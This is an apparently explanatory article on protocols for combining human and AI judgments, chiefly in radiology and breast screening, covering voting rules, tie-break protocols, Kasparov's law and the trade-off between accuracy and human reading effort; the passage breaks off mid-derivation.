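# Interaction protocols for human-AI teams: how judgments are combined, and what accuracy costs in human effort

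## What an interaction protocol is, and how accuracy and effort are measured

An interaction protocol is a set of rules for reaching one decision when people and an AI system judge the same case. A case may be a medical scan, a news claim, a possibly faked video or a question about next year's politics. Much of the evidence comes from radiology, where pairs of doctors already read the same images under fixed rules and specialists are so scarce that every extra reading matters.

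Suppose radiologist A sees a likely tumour on a breast X-ray, radiologist B sees nothing wrong, and an AI system's output is "tumour". Whether the woman is called back for tests, and how many human readings that decision takes, depends on how the hospital uses the radiologists and the AI. If A works alone, the hospital calls her back after one reading. If it calls women back only when both radiologists want to, it sends her home after two. If it compares A's answer with the AI's and asks B only when they differ, it calls her back after one reading, because A and the AI agree. If B reads first under the same rule, the decision takes two readings, because B and the AI differ and A has to decide. If B sees the AI's output before answering, the result depends on how much B trusts it. Requiring both radiologists to agree misses the cancer if the woman has it, but spares her a false alarm if she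 is healthy.

### The four choices that make a protocol

*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) defines a human-AI collaboration protocol as an integrated set of rules for whether and how people interact with an AI tool in a decision task. Four choices largely determine a protocol: who judges, in what order, who sees whose answer, and how disagreements are settled. Breast screening programs already had to make all four choices before AI was introduced.

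In double reading, two readers judge every case. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, the European standard is double reading with a third reader, the arbiter, to settle disagreements, while a single reader is the norm in the United States. Arbitration varies from place to place. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, drew on a trial at 46 English centres, of which 13 sent disagreements to a third reader and 33 to a group of two or more. To limit recalls, some centres also used arbitration for cases in which both readers wanted to recall the woman for tests.

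*Studying human-AI collaboration protocols* (Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza, 2021) reserves "double reading" for readers who judge separately and "dual reading" for readers who discuss the case and write the report together, but other papers use "dual" for both. The 2021 paper also describes "pseudo-arbitration", in which a third reader does not know that the other two disagreed and the majority decides.

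Adding a second reader finds more disease but also leads to more referrals. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* estimates that a second radiologist, with a discussion of disagreements, would have found 37 more cancers, raising the share detected from 63.9% to 68.6%. It would also have meant 148 more referrals, raising the share of women referred from 1.24% to 1.36%. Some disagreements don't affect the patient's care. In three papers on CT scans after injuries, reviewed in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018), initial readings were discordant in 26–37% of cases, but in one of the three the second reader changed the patient's care in only 2.3%.

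Who sees whose answer affects the decisions a team makes. Cooper and colleagues compared second readers who could see the first reader's decision with second readers who could not, across 1,119,191 women. When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, the probability that the second reader also recalled her was 74.7% if the earlier decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader had not recalled her, visibility made no difference. So some second readers were following a recall they would not have made themselves, and many of those cases would have skipped arbitration because the two recorded decisions agreed. After arbitration, the programme recalled 3.96% of women when the earlier decision was hidden and 4.16% when it was visible, and found cancer at about the same rate. The comparison was not randomised. First readers, who had no earlier decision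 to follow, also recalled fewer women where the second reader worked blind, so part of the gap probably comes from differences between the centres.

### From people alone to AI alone

When the readers include an AI system, the same four choices produce a range of protocols. Different research groups have given these protocols their own names, so the literature looks more varied than it is.

| Protocol | Steps | Other names | Human readings per case |
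|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | One person judges without AI | Foreclosure | 1 |
| Human-first advice | A person records a judgment, sees the AI's answer, then confirms or revises | Inhibition, sequential, update | 2 |
| AI-first advice | A person sees the case together with the AI's answer, then decides | Traditional, concurrent | 1 |
| Tie-break protocol | A person and the AI judge separately; a second person decides if they differ | Displacement, hybrid confirmation tree | 2 minus the agreement rate |
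| AI alone | The AI's answer stands | Replacement, out-of-the-loop | 0 |

*Five Degrees of Separation* borrows the terms "foreclosure", "inhibition", "displacement" and "replacement" from the design researcher James Pierce. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) call the tie-break protocol a "hybrid confirmation tree" in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. The agreement rate in the last column is the share of cases on which the first person and the AI give the same answer. It ranged from 61% to 74% in the four medical studies in *Five Degrees of Separation*, two of which used a simulated AI, so a tie-break there would take 1.26 to 1.39 human readings per case. Double reading without AI also belongs in the top row, at two readings per case plus arbitration.

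The rows are not ordered by the AI's influence. Under the tie-break protocol, nobody sees the AI's answer, but it determines which cases get a second look. Routing combines the protocols at the two ends of the table by giving some cases to the AI alone and the rest to people, usually based on the AI's confidence.

### Measures of accuracy

Suppose that 1,000 scans include 100 with a tumour, and that five ways of reading them give these invented results.

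| | Tumours found (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 80 | 90 | 80% | 90% | 89.0% |
| AI, threshold 0.5 | 75 | 45 | 75% | 95% | 93.0% |
| AI, threshold 0.3 | 90 | 180 | 90% | 80% | 81.0% |
| Radiologist with AI advice | 82 | 63 | 82% | 93% | 91.9% |
| Tie-break protocol | 85 | 36 | 85% | 96% | 94.9% |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that a reader or protocol calls positive, and specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it calls negative. Accuracy is the share of all cases it gets right, which mostly reflects specificity when disease is rare. Calling all these scans clear would be 90% accurate, one percentage point better than the radiologist. In the English data, where screening found cancer in 0.86% of women, calling everyone healthy would be about 99% accurate. Screening studies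 therefore report sensitivity and specificity, or stand-ins such as cancers detected and women recalled.

The AI appears twice because it outputs a score, here between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the operating threshold above which a score counts as positive. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 finds 15 more tumours but causes 135 more false alarms, with no change to the software. Berger and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage of having a machine in the team, since it is hard to train people to make one kind of error rather than the other.

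The same two rows illustrate calibration. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the event occurs, so about 40% of scans with a score near 0.4 should contain a tumour. Lowering the threshold turns 150 more scans positive, all with scores between the two thresholds. If the scores were calibrated, between 45 and 75 of those scans would have tumours, but only 15 do. The AI overstates the risk in that range, which does a good deal of harm if a radiologist reads "0.4" as a 40% chance, though none if the scores are used only with a fixed threshold.

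Complementarity means that a combination is more accurate than both the people alone and the AI alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of chess research, separate it from the easier achievement of helping the person. Write P(H) for the performance of the human, P(A) for that of the AI and P(H+A) for that of the two together. Then

- augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)
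- synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

and complementarity is positive synergy. In the table, AI advice adds 2.9 points to the radiologist's accuracy but leaves the pair 1.1 points below the AI at threshold 0.5. The tie-break protocol beats that AI by 1.9 points. A study that reported only the comparison with the unaided radiologist would make both look like successes. The two authors cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which, on average, combinations did better than people alone but not better than the stronger of the two partners.

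Whether a protocol counts as complementary also depends on which AI and which people it is compared with. Even the advice protocol would count as complementary against the AI at threshold 0.3, which is 81% accurate, so a badly set threshold can make a protocol look complementary. Berger and colleagues use a stricter human comparison, requiring the tie-break protocol to beat a majority vote of three people as well as one person and the AI. This is a fairer test because the protocol may use two people on a case.

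### Three meanings of efficiency

"Efficient" may mean different things in different papers on protocols. In their 2021 paper, Cabitza and colleagues divide the number of correct cases by the total number of single judgments, counting the AI's judgments the same as human ones. *Five Degrees of Separation* counts only human judgments, which gives human readings per case. Effort can also be measured by the time readers take. In an invented example with 100 scans, a radiologist needs 2 minutes per scan unaided, 1.5 minutes per scan with the AI's marks on the image, and 4 minutes for each of the 60 harder scans that an AI passes on under routing.

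| | Correct | Judgments, AI included | Correct per judgment | Human readings per case | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist alone | 80 | 100 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 200 min |
| AI-first advice | 86 | 200 | 0.43 | 1.0 | 150 min |
| Routing | 85 | 160 | 0.53 | 0.6 | 240 min |

The lone radiologist wins on correct cases per judgment, routing on human readings, and AI-first advice on time.

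A protocol that takes two judgments on every case cannot score above 0.50 on correct cases per judgment, even if it never errs, so any single reader who is right more than half the time will beat it. The measure makes sense if an AI judgment costs about as much as a radiologist's, which is rare. Cabitza and colleagues also report a weighted mean of efficiency and accuracy that gives accuracy more weight. Human readings per case better suits the usual situation, in which specialists are scarce and running the software again is cheap, but it is a crude count because some readings take much more work than others. Under human-first advice, the "second reading" may be a glance by someone who has just studied the scan, whereas arbitration in most of the English centres took at least two people, on a case on which two readers had already disagreed. Reading time would reflect both differences, but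 it depends on the screen layout, the mix of cases and the readers' experience, so figures from one hospital generalise poorly to others.

### Kasparov's law

The best-known claim that process can matter more than the quality of the players comes from chess. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both used PCs running chess programs. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls that this was because the machine had removed his advantage in calculating tactics.

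In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) lists their ratings as 1685 and 1398. The field included grandmasters rated about 1,000 points higher. Kasparov concluded that a "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten a strong computer on its own and, more remarkably to him, a "strong human + machine + inferior process". Others later called this Kasparov's law.

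The winners described their process in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They chose candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from experience or from the consensus of the programs. Each man analysed different lines, and when one found something strong, they examined it together and compared the programs' evaluations. They also knew how each program tended to judge particular kinds of position. The phrase "weak human" understates how well prepared they were. In the decisive game of the final, Stephen's opening preparation lasted seventeen moves, and he had tried that opening in hundreds of earlier games on the site. We can't tell from one tournament how much of their success came from the process and how much from the preparation.

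Kasparov's law is therefore a conjecture. Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2021 paper, where they test it on knee scans, because what counts as weak, strong or a better process changes with the task. Results from chess suggest that the benefit of teaming may also depend on how evenly matched the partners are. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that human-machine teams consistently took first place in eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Shoresh and Loewenstein then simulated such teams by pairing a program trained to imitate human players with one trained purely by self-play, and had a third program pick a move whenever the two differed. With evenly matched partners, the best of these teams scored 0.54 points a game, against 0.40 for the stronger partner alone. The gain vanished in the two most unequal pairings. An idealised selector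 that could simulate the opponent's replies still found gains there, so the weaker partner had useful moves to contribute, and the difficulty was knowing when to choose them.

Chess engines have since pulled far ahead of people. In an interview published by chess24 (2017), Kasparov still thought that a good enough operator with several programs could beat the best single program. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) that engines had for years been too strong for that, and that software now chooses which engine to trust. Ciancarini and Pareschi explain that once the machine is much better at choosing moves, a person has far more chances to spoil its choice than to improve it. In the knee-scan test, the radiologists and AI models were much more closely matched. The ten radiologists scored between 79% and 84%, and the two AI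 models scored 82% and 85%.

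## Voting rules for two or three readers

The simplest way to combine a person's judgment with an AI's is to let them vote. Two voters can tie, so the rule also needs a way to settle disagreements. A third reader can decide, the more confident reader can win, or "abnormal" can always win. Cabitza and colleagues tried eight such rules in their 2021 test of Kasparov's law, using the same knee scans, radiologists and AI for each.

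### The knee MRI study

Twelve radiologists, most of them from an orthopaedic hospital in Milan, each read MRI images of 427 knees from a public Stanford collection and judged whether the knee was abnormal, meaning that it had a torn ligament or meniscus. They also rated their confidence in each judgment on a five-step scale and the complexity of each case on a four-step scale. The researchers discarded the most accurate radiologist (86.18%) and the least accurate (77.52%) as outliers, leaving ten.

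They then trained two neural networks on the remaining 702 cases. On the 427 test cases, MobileNet was 81.72% accurate and InceptionV3 was 84.54% accurate. The researchers used MobileNet, the weaker network, as the second reader in every team, between two radiologists. They kept InceptionV3 out of the teams and used it as the "strong machine" that the teams had to beat. It was more accurate than any of the ten radiologists in the analysis, but not more accurate than the one the researchers had dropped.

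The teams were simulated from recorded answers. Ten radiologists make 90 ordered pairs, and for each pair the researchers looked up the answers in the order the rule required. No reader saw anyone else's answer.

Call the radiologist who reads first A and the one who may read last B. The eight rules then work as follows.

- Simple majority: A and the network judge every case. If they agree, their answer stands. If they differ, B reads the case and B's vote decides.
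- Accuracy-weighted majority: the same readers judge the same cases, but each vote counts in proportion to the reader's overall accuracy.
- Confidence-weighted majority: each vote counts in proportion to the reader's confidence on that case, so one very sure reader can outweigh two hesitant ones.
- Specificity-oriented: if A calls the knee normal, the case is closed. If A calls it abnormal, the network judges it too, and B reads it only if the network disagrees with A. A knee therefore needs two votes to count as abnormal.
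- Sensitivity-oriented: this is the mirror image. "Abnormal" from A closes the case, while "normal" from A brings in the network and, if the network disagrees, B.
- Cautious: A and the network each supply an answer, a confidence and a complexity rating, all on a scale from 0 to 1. If their confidences differ by at least 0.17 and the average complexity is no more than 0.70, the more confident answer stands. Otherwise B reads the case and the majority decides. The paper doesn't explain how a neural network rates complexity.
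- Presumptuous: the more confident of A and the network wins, and B reads the case only if their confidences are equal.
- OR rule: "abnormal" from A closes the case. If A calls the knee normal, the network's answer stands. B never reads.

Cabitza and colleagues also split the ten radiologists into a strong five, who averaged 82.34%, and a weak five, who averaged 79.20%. The averages here are for the 20 teams that combined strong radiologists with MobileNet. Efficiency is the number of correct cases per judgment, counting the network's judgments.

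| Rule (strong teams) | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 88.15% | 83.25% | 92.12% | 38.35% |
| Accuracy-weighted majority | 88.15% | 83.25% | 92.12% | 38.35% |
| Confidence-weighted majority | 88.17% | 83.19% | 92.20% | 38.37% |
| Cautious | 87.29% | 80.92% | 92.46% | 39.63% |
| Specificity-oriented | 85.27% | 75.86% | 92.88% | 54.40% |
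| Sensitivity-oriented | 85.22% | 84.97% | 85.42% | 49.26% |
| Presumptuous | 83.79% | 76.75% | 89.49% | 41.90% |
| OR rule | 82.67% | 95.18% | 72.54% | 52.44% |

The first two rows are identical because all the readers were between 79% and 84% accurate. Any two of them together outweigh the third, so weighting by accuracy can never overturn a majority. It would matter only in a team where one member was far more accurate than the others. Confidence varies much more from case to case, but weighting votes by it changed accuracy by only 0.02 points.

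Majority voting can raise both sensitivity and specificity, which the OR rule can't. The published averages imply that a strong radiologist reading alone found about 78% of the abnormal knees and cleared about 86% of the normal ones. Majority voting raised both figures by five or six percentage points. The OR rule raised sensitivity by about 17 points and lowered specificity by nearly 14, much as a lower operating threshold would. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, a study of radiologists' pooled votes, also found that true positives rose and false positives fell as groups grew, up to a size of about nine. In the knee data, most of the benefit came from going from one reader to three, and there was little to gain beyond five.

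A majority vote among three readers fails when at least two of them are wrong. Cabitza and colleagues write that, if readers err independently, the vote's error rate scales roughly as the cube of a single reader's error rate, but the cube is the chance that all three are wrong. With independent errors, the strong teams would have got about 9% of cases wrong. They got 12% wrong, which suggests that readers tended to misread the same knees.

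### Accuracy against effort

Majority voting is 2.9 percentage points more accurate than the specificity-oriented rule but less efficient by the paper's measure, with 38 correct cases per 100 judgments compared with 54. Dividing accuracy by efficiency gives an average of 2.30 judgments per case for majority voting and 1.57 for the specificity-oriented rule, which closes a case after one reading if A calls it normal.

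To weigh the two quantities against each other, the paper uses a weighted harmonic mean:

F = (1 + β²) × accuracy × efficiency / (accuracy + β² × efficiency)

The weight β expresses how much more accuracy matters than efficiency, and the paper sets it at 2. Because efficiency is accuracy divided by the number of judgments per case, n, the formula reduces to

F = (1 + β²) × accuracy / (n + β²)

The combined score is accuracy with a discount for every judgment after the first. At β = 2, going from one judgment to two lowers the score by a sixth. A strong radiologist working alone would score 82.3 and InceptionV3 alone 84.5, while the best of the eight team rules scores 76.6, so judged by this score alone, it would be better not to use a team.

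The ranking of the rules also depends heavily on β. The table shows the published score for strong teams (β = 2) and the scores calculated from the same data at β = 1 and β = 5. The last column uses human readings instead of all judgments.

| Rule (strong teams) | Judgments per case | Human readings per case | Score, β = 1 | Score, β = 2 | Score, β = 5 | Score, β = 2, human readings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
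| Simple majority | 2.30 | 1.30 | 53.4 | 70.0 | 84.0 | 83.2 |
| Cautious | 2.20 | 1.20 | 54.5 | 70.4 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| Specificity-oriented | 1.57 | 1.14 | 66.4 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 82.9 |
| Sensitivity-oriented | 1.73 | 1.15 | 62.4 | 74.4 | 82.9 | 82.7 |
| Presumptuous | 2.00 | 1.00 | 55.9 | 69.8 | 80.7 | 83.8 |
| OR rule | 1.58 | 1.00 | 64.2 | 74.1 | 80.9 | 82.7 |

The specificity-oriented rule outperforms majority voting until β reaches about 4.5, above which majority voting does better. The data give no reason to prefer a β of 2 over 5. The paper chooses 2 on the grounds that a correct diagnosis matters more than saved effort, but that would justify any value above 1.

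### Counting only human readings

In a footnote, the researchers put one AI vendor's fee at a dollar a scan and the price of a radiologist's report on a knee MRI in Italy at roughly 30 euros. At those prices, human readings account for nearly all of the cost.

Under majority voting, the network judges every case, so 1.30 of the 2.30 judgments are human. The OR rule uses exactly one human reading, since only A reads. Under the specificity-oriented rule, the network judges only the knees that A calls abnormal. Strong radiologists called about 42% of the knees abnormal, so the 1.57 judgments consist of one by A, 0.42 by the network and about 0.14 by B, which makes 1.14 human readings. The presumptuous rule uses 1.00 human readings, so B hardly ever read, presumably because a network's confidence can take any value and seldom exactly equals a rating on a five-step scale.

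The gap between majority voting and the specificity-oriented rule shrinks from 0.73 judgments per case to about 0.15 when only human readings are counted. Over 1,000 knees, majority voting takes about 155 more human readings and gets 29 more cases right, or about five readings for each extra correct diagnosis. A hospital can at least debate whether one more correct diagnosis is worth five readings, which is hard to do with a harmonic mean.

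The order is almost reversed in the last column of the table. The specificity-oriented rule falls from first place to fourth, and the presumptuous rule rises from last to second. The presumptuous rule had looked wasteful only because it runs the software on every case. It is also more accurate than the OR rule, 83.79% to 82.67%, with the same single human reading, though the OR rule finds far more of the abnormal knees. The cautious rule comes first. It is less than a percentage point less accurate than majority voting and uses about 96 fewer human readings per 1,000 cases. These differences are small, however, and the cautious rule needs two extra ratings for every case, which also take time. A network working alone uses no human readings and would score above 100, so the measure is useful for ranking teams that include a person but not for deciding whether to include one.

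### Can weak teams beat strong ones?

The second half of Kasparov's law is that weaker people with a better process can beat stronger people with a worse one. This held in the knee study in the sense that weak teams using simple majority were more accurate, at 87.03%, than strong teams using any of four other rules. Strong teams were 85.27% accurate with the specificity-oriented rule, 85.22% with the sensitivity-oriented rule, 83.79% with the presumptuous rule and 82.67% with the OR rule.

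It did not hold against strong teams that also used majority voting (88.15%) or those that used the cautious rule (87.29%). Neither difference was statistically significant. Majority voting still narrowed the gap between the groups, from 3.1 points between the average weak and strong radiologists to 1.1 points between their teams. When reading alone, the two groups had found about the same share of abnormal knees, but the weak readers had raised more false alarms. Majority voting removes many of these because a second reader has to agree that a knee is abnormal.

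Weak teams under majority voting used 1.32 human readings per case, while the strong teams they beat used between 1.00 and 1.15. The paper does not discuss this difference, but it means the "better process" consisted partly of more labour. In the published pairings, no weak team was more accurate than a strong team that used at least as many human readings. The result is still useful to a hospital with several average readers and no outstanding ones, which can improve accuracy by adding readings. It is weaker evidence that process can replace skill with the same number of human readings.

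Whether a voting rule is inferior also depends on its purpose. Strong teams using the specificity-oriented rule were less accurate than weak teams using the majority rule, but they achieved the rule's aim of higher specificity, 92.88% against 90.47%.

These results are less certain than the significance tests suggest. Cabitza and colleagues treated each team as a separate observation, but the 20 weak teams were drawn from only five people, each in eight teams, and every team had the same network. Under simple majority, swapping A and B never changes the final answer, so the 20 teams produced ten distinct results, each counted twice. The p-value of 0.017 for weak majority teams against strong specificity-oriented ones is therefore too small. The pattern across rules is dependable because it is large and makes sense, but any single difference of one or two points is not.

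### The strong machine at one threshold

The first half of Kasparov's law compares the team with a strong machine. Averaged over all 90 teams, simple majority was 87.66% accurate and InceptionV3 84.54%, a difference of about 13 knees in 427. But they made very different errors. InceptionV3 found 181 of the 191 abnormal knees and raised 56 false alarms among the 236 normal ones, while the majority teams found about 158 and raised about 20. The teams were more accurate because they avoided more false alarms than they missed additional abnormal knees. If missing an abnormal knee is twice as bad as raising a false alarm, InceptionV3 is the better choice.

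A higher operating threshold would have shifted that balance and might have made InceptionV3 more accurate overall. The paper plots ROC curves, which show how each network's errors change with the threshold, but compares the teams with only a single point. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) describes a fairer method for mammography. It builds a joint curve for the radiologist and the AI from their separate curves and the correlation between their scores, with healthy and diseased patients treated separately. Researchers can then compare sensitivities at the same specificity. Without this analysis of the knee data, the claim that the teams beat the strong machine holds only for the threshold tested.

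### A second test, with X-rays of the spine

In a follow-up, *Validating Kasparov's Law Through Human–AI Collaboration in Clinical Diagnosis*, Papale, Lopiano and colleagues (2025) came to almost the opposite conclusion about majority voting. They had 16 radiologists judge 18 X-rays for fractures and paired them with a simulated AI that was 89% accurate and had calibrated confidence. Simple majority was 82% accurate, worse than the AI alone. The accuracy-oriented, confidence-oriented and presumptuous rules reached 91–92%.

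Some of these rules share names with rules in the knee study but work differently. The 2021 rules added up the readers' weights on each side of a vote, so two mediocre readers outvoted one good one. In the follow-up, the accuracy-oriented rule compares the lone dissenter with the average of the other two, so an AI that is more accurate than that average wins even when both radiologists disagree with it. The new presumptuous rule follows the more confident reader if both readers pass an accuracy threshold, and otherwise follows the more accurate one. With an 89% accurate AI in the team, rules like these will often just return the AI's answer, which largely explains why they beat a majority of less accurate people.

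This makes the two studies easier to reconcile. Equal votes suit a team whose members are about equally good, as in the knee study, but when one member is clearly better, a rule that lets that member outvote the others is more accurate. It is hard to tell from 18 X-rays how much the winning rules improved on the AI alone. An accuracy of 89% means 16 right and two wrong, and teams using those rules got, on average, about half an X-ray more right than the AI did.

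Papale and colleagues also found that weak radiologists with superior rules beat strong radiologists with inferior ones. But they had classed the rules as superior or inferior by their performance in the same experiment, so the comparison was partly decided in advance. *Process over Skill* (Cabitza, 2026), a fuller account of the same design, reports that the best rules brought strong clinicians to as much as 97% and weak ones to 92%, and that the strong gained little overall and sometimes got worse. Cabitza now treats Kasparov's law more modestly, as a framework for comparing processes on a particular task.

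### When the condition is rare

Nearly half of the knees in the 2021 study were abnormal. In screening, the share is often 1% or less, and that changes which rule is best even if the readers perform as before. The table applies the strong teams' sensitivity and specificity to the study's mix of cases and to a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the condition.

| Rule | Found, study mix (of 191) | False alarms, study mix (of 236) | Found at 1% (of 100) | False alarms at 1% (of 9,900) | Accuracy at 1% |
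|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 159 | 19 | 83 | 780 | 92.0% |
| Specificity-oriented | 145 | 17 | 76 | 705 | 92.7% |
| OR rule | 182 | 65 | 95 | 2,719 | 72.8% |

With the study's mix of normal and abnormal cases, switching from majority voting to the OR rule adds two false alarms for each additional injury found, which many doctors would accept. If only 1% of cases were abnormal, the switch would add about 160 false alarms for each additional injury found. Only one in thirty people flagged by the OR rule would then have an injury, compared with roughly one in ten under majority voting. The specificity-oriented rule was nearly three percentage points less accurate than majority voting in the study, but it becomes slightly more accurate when fewer than about 9% of cases are abnormal.

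*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives a general condition that explains the shift. If a rule keeps the shared answer whenever the person and the AI agree, the pair is more accurate than either member alone exactly when the rule is right in most disagreements where the person's answer prevails and in most where the AI's does. A strict OR rule calls every disputed case abnormal, so most of the cases that only the person called abnormal must be abnormal, and so must most of those that only the AI did. The AND rule, which calls a case abnormal only when both do, needs most cases in each group to be normal.

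Suppose a radiologist and an AI each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and err independently. A disputed case is then more likely to be abnormal than normal only if more than 36% of all cases are abnormal. Above that prevalence, the OR rule is more accurate than either reader alone, and below it the AND rule is. But accuracy weights a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. A screening programme that gives a miss fifty times the weight of a false alarm will accept the OR rule at a much lower prevalence.

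There are signs that readers behave differently when disease is rare, which the analysis above doesn't account for. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, after a first reading by a colleague or an AI. After reweighting to a prevalence of 0.6%, the estimated recall rate was 16.8% when a person had read first and 20.8% when the AI had. The English programme described earlier recalled about 4% of women. The countries and procedures differ, but a fourfold gap suggests that radiologists who see a cancer every few cases recall far more women than they would in an ordinary clinic. The false alarms in the table above may be overstated for the same reason.

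If readers do adapt, the advice about voting rules can reverse. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, model readers who have already adjusted their own thresholds to how common the condition is and how serious each error is. They show that for large groups of independent readers, the quorum (the share of positive votes needed for a positive decision) should lie between a single reader's false-positive rate and sensitivity. A majority rule meets this requirement only if sensitivity and specificity are both above 50%. When the condition is rare or false alarms are serious, readers may become so reluctant to call a case positive that their sensitivity falls below 50%, and the group then needs a quorum smaller than a majority.

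A majority vote among three readers can find fewer cancers than one reader alone. Suppose each reader finds 40% of cancers and raises false alarms on 1% of healthy women, independently of the others. Among 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, one reader finds 40 cancers and raises 99 false alarms. A majority vote finds only 35, with 3 false alarms. Recalling every woman flagged by at least one reader finds 78, with 294 false alarms. The readers are already cautious about recalling women, and a majority rule adds to that caution. So besides prevalence, a programme needs its readers' sensitivity and specificity, measured on its own cases, to choose a voting rule.

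A very specific AI keeps false alarms low under the OR rule, even when disease is rare. Salzmann, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, counted a hip fracture as found if either the radiologist or a commercial AI gave a definite positive. Excluding doubtful readings, the combination had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.5%. At 1% prevalence, that would mean about 50 false alarms per 10,000 people instead of 2,719. The study included only 197 X-rays of unbroken hips, however, so the true figure could be several times higher. The AI alone had the same sensitivity and specificity to one decimal place, and missed two fractures, as did the combination. The radiologists' contribution was to give definite answers on X-rays that the AI had marked as doubtful.

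With a less specific AI, a programme can keep the OR rule's extra detections by having a person check each additional flag before anyone is recalled. In the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the AI flagged 1,345 screens for an additional human review, and the reviewers recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer. Recalling everyone flagged would have meant more than 120 recalls for each of those cancers instead of five. However, a human check can also discard correct alarms. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, which covered 50,000 women, human arbitration removed many of the AI's false recalls but also overruled it on some cancers that were found only later, between screenings or at the next round.

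## Independent judgments with a human tie-break

The knee study's simple majority rule, in which radiologist B voted only if radiologist A and the network differed, is the same as the tie-break protocol. *Confirmation trees* (Andersen, Analytis and colleagues, 2023) proposed this protocol for decisions that people are reluctant to leave to an algorithm, or that the law may not allow an algorithm to make. Because a second person decides whenever the first person and the AI differ, the final answer is always one that at least one person gave.

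### Accuracy and human readings

Suppose each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability m, and that they all err independently. On a yes-or-no question, the final answer is right in three situations:

- The first person and the AI are both right, with probability hm.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right, with probability h²(1−m).
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right, with probability (1−h)mh.

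Adding these gives

accuracy = hm + h²(1−m) + (1−h)mh

The number of human readings per case is 2 minus the agreement rate. The first person and the AI agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

human readings per case = 2 − [hm + (1−h)(1−m)]

If h and m are both 0.8, the three terms are 0.64, 0.128 and 0.128, and the accuracy is 0.896. The person and the AI agree on 68% of cases, so the protocol takes 1.32 human readings per case. A majority vote of three people, in which the third reads only if the first two differ, has the same accuracy but takes 2.32 readings, so replacing one of the first two readers with an equally accurate AI saves one human reading per case. Compared with one person, the protocol adds 9.6 percentage points of accuracy for 0.32 extra readings per case, or about three readings for each additional correct answer.

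This protocol still gets 10.4% of cases wrong. In 4% of cases, the first person and the AI agree on the wrong answer, so nobody checks it again. In another 6.4%, they disagree and the second person picks the wrong answer.

| AI accuracy (people 80% accurate) | Tie-break protocol | Three-person majority | Human readings, tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 83.2% | 89.6% | 1.44 |
| 70% | 86.4% | 89.6% | 1.38 |
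| 80% | 89.6% | 89.6% | 1.32 |
| 90% | 92.8% | 89.6% | 1.26 |
| 95% | 94.4% | 89.6% | 1.23 |

A better AI improves accuracy and saves effort, because it agrees with the first person more often. The effort formula fits real data well. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes ten datasets, mainly to compare the protocol with AI advice. The share of cases needing a second person ranged from 22% for judging whether book reviews were positive to 49% for spotting fake hotel reviews. The formula gives 24% for the book reviews, where people were 88% accurate and the AI 84%, and 49% for the hotel reviews, where people were 51% accurate and the AI 87%.

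The second person is needed because two answers alone don't contain enough information to settle a disagreement. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) point out in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that if one person and one AI settle disagreements by coin toss, the team's accuracy is the average of theirs, however much their errors overlap. To do better, a protocol has to use more information, such as each party's confidence or a third judgment.

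The choice of tie-breaker also matters. If all three readers are 80% accurate, the protocol's accuracy is 89.6%. Replacing the tie-breaker with an expert who is 90% accurate raises it to 92.8%, and the expert reads only 32% of cases. Swapping the expert with the first human reader would give the same accuracy, but the expert would have to read every case. *Beyond AI advice* accordingly suggests using senior doctors as tie-breakers for junior colleagues. The calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of the expert, because it assumes that disputed cases are no harder than the rest.

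### When the protocol beats the AI

The accuracy formula simplifies to h² + 2h(1−h)m. The first term covers cases in which both people would be right, and the second covers cases in which they would differ and the AI is right. When the two people would differ, the final answer is always the AI's, because it matches either the first person's answer, which settles the case without a tie-break, or the second person's, which breaks the tie. The final answer therefore differs from the AI's only when both people disagree with it.

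This gives the condition for beating the AI. The protocol is more accurate when h² + 2h(1−h)m is greater than m, which rearranges to

m < h² / (h² + (1−h)²)

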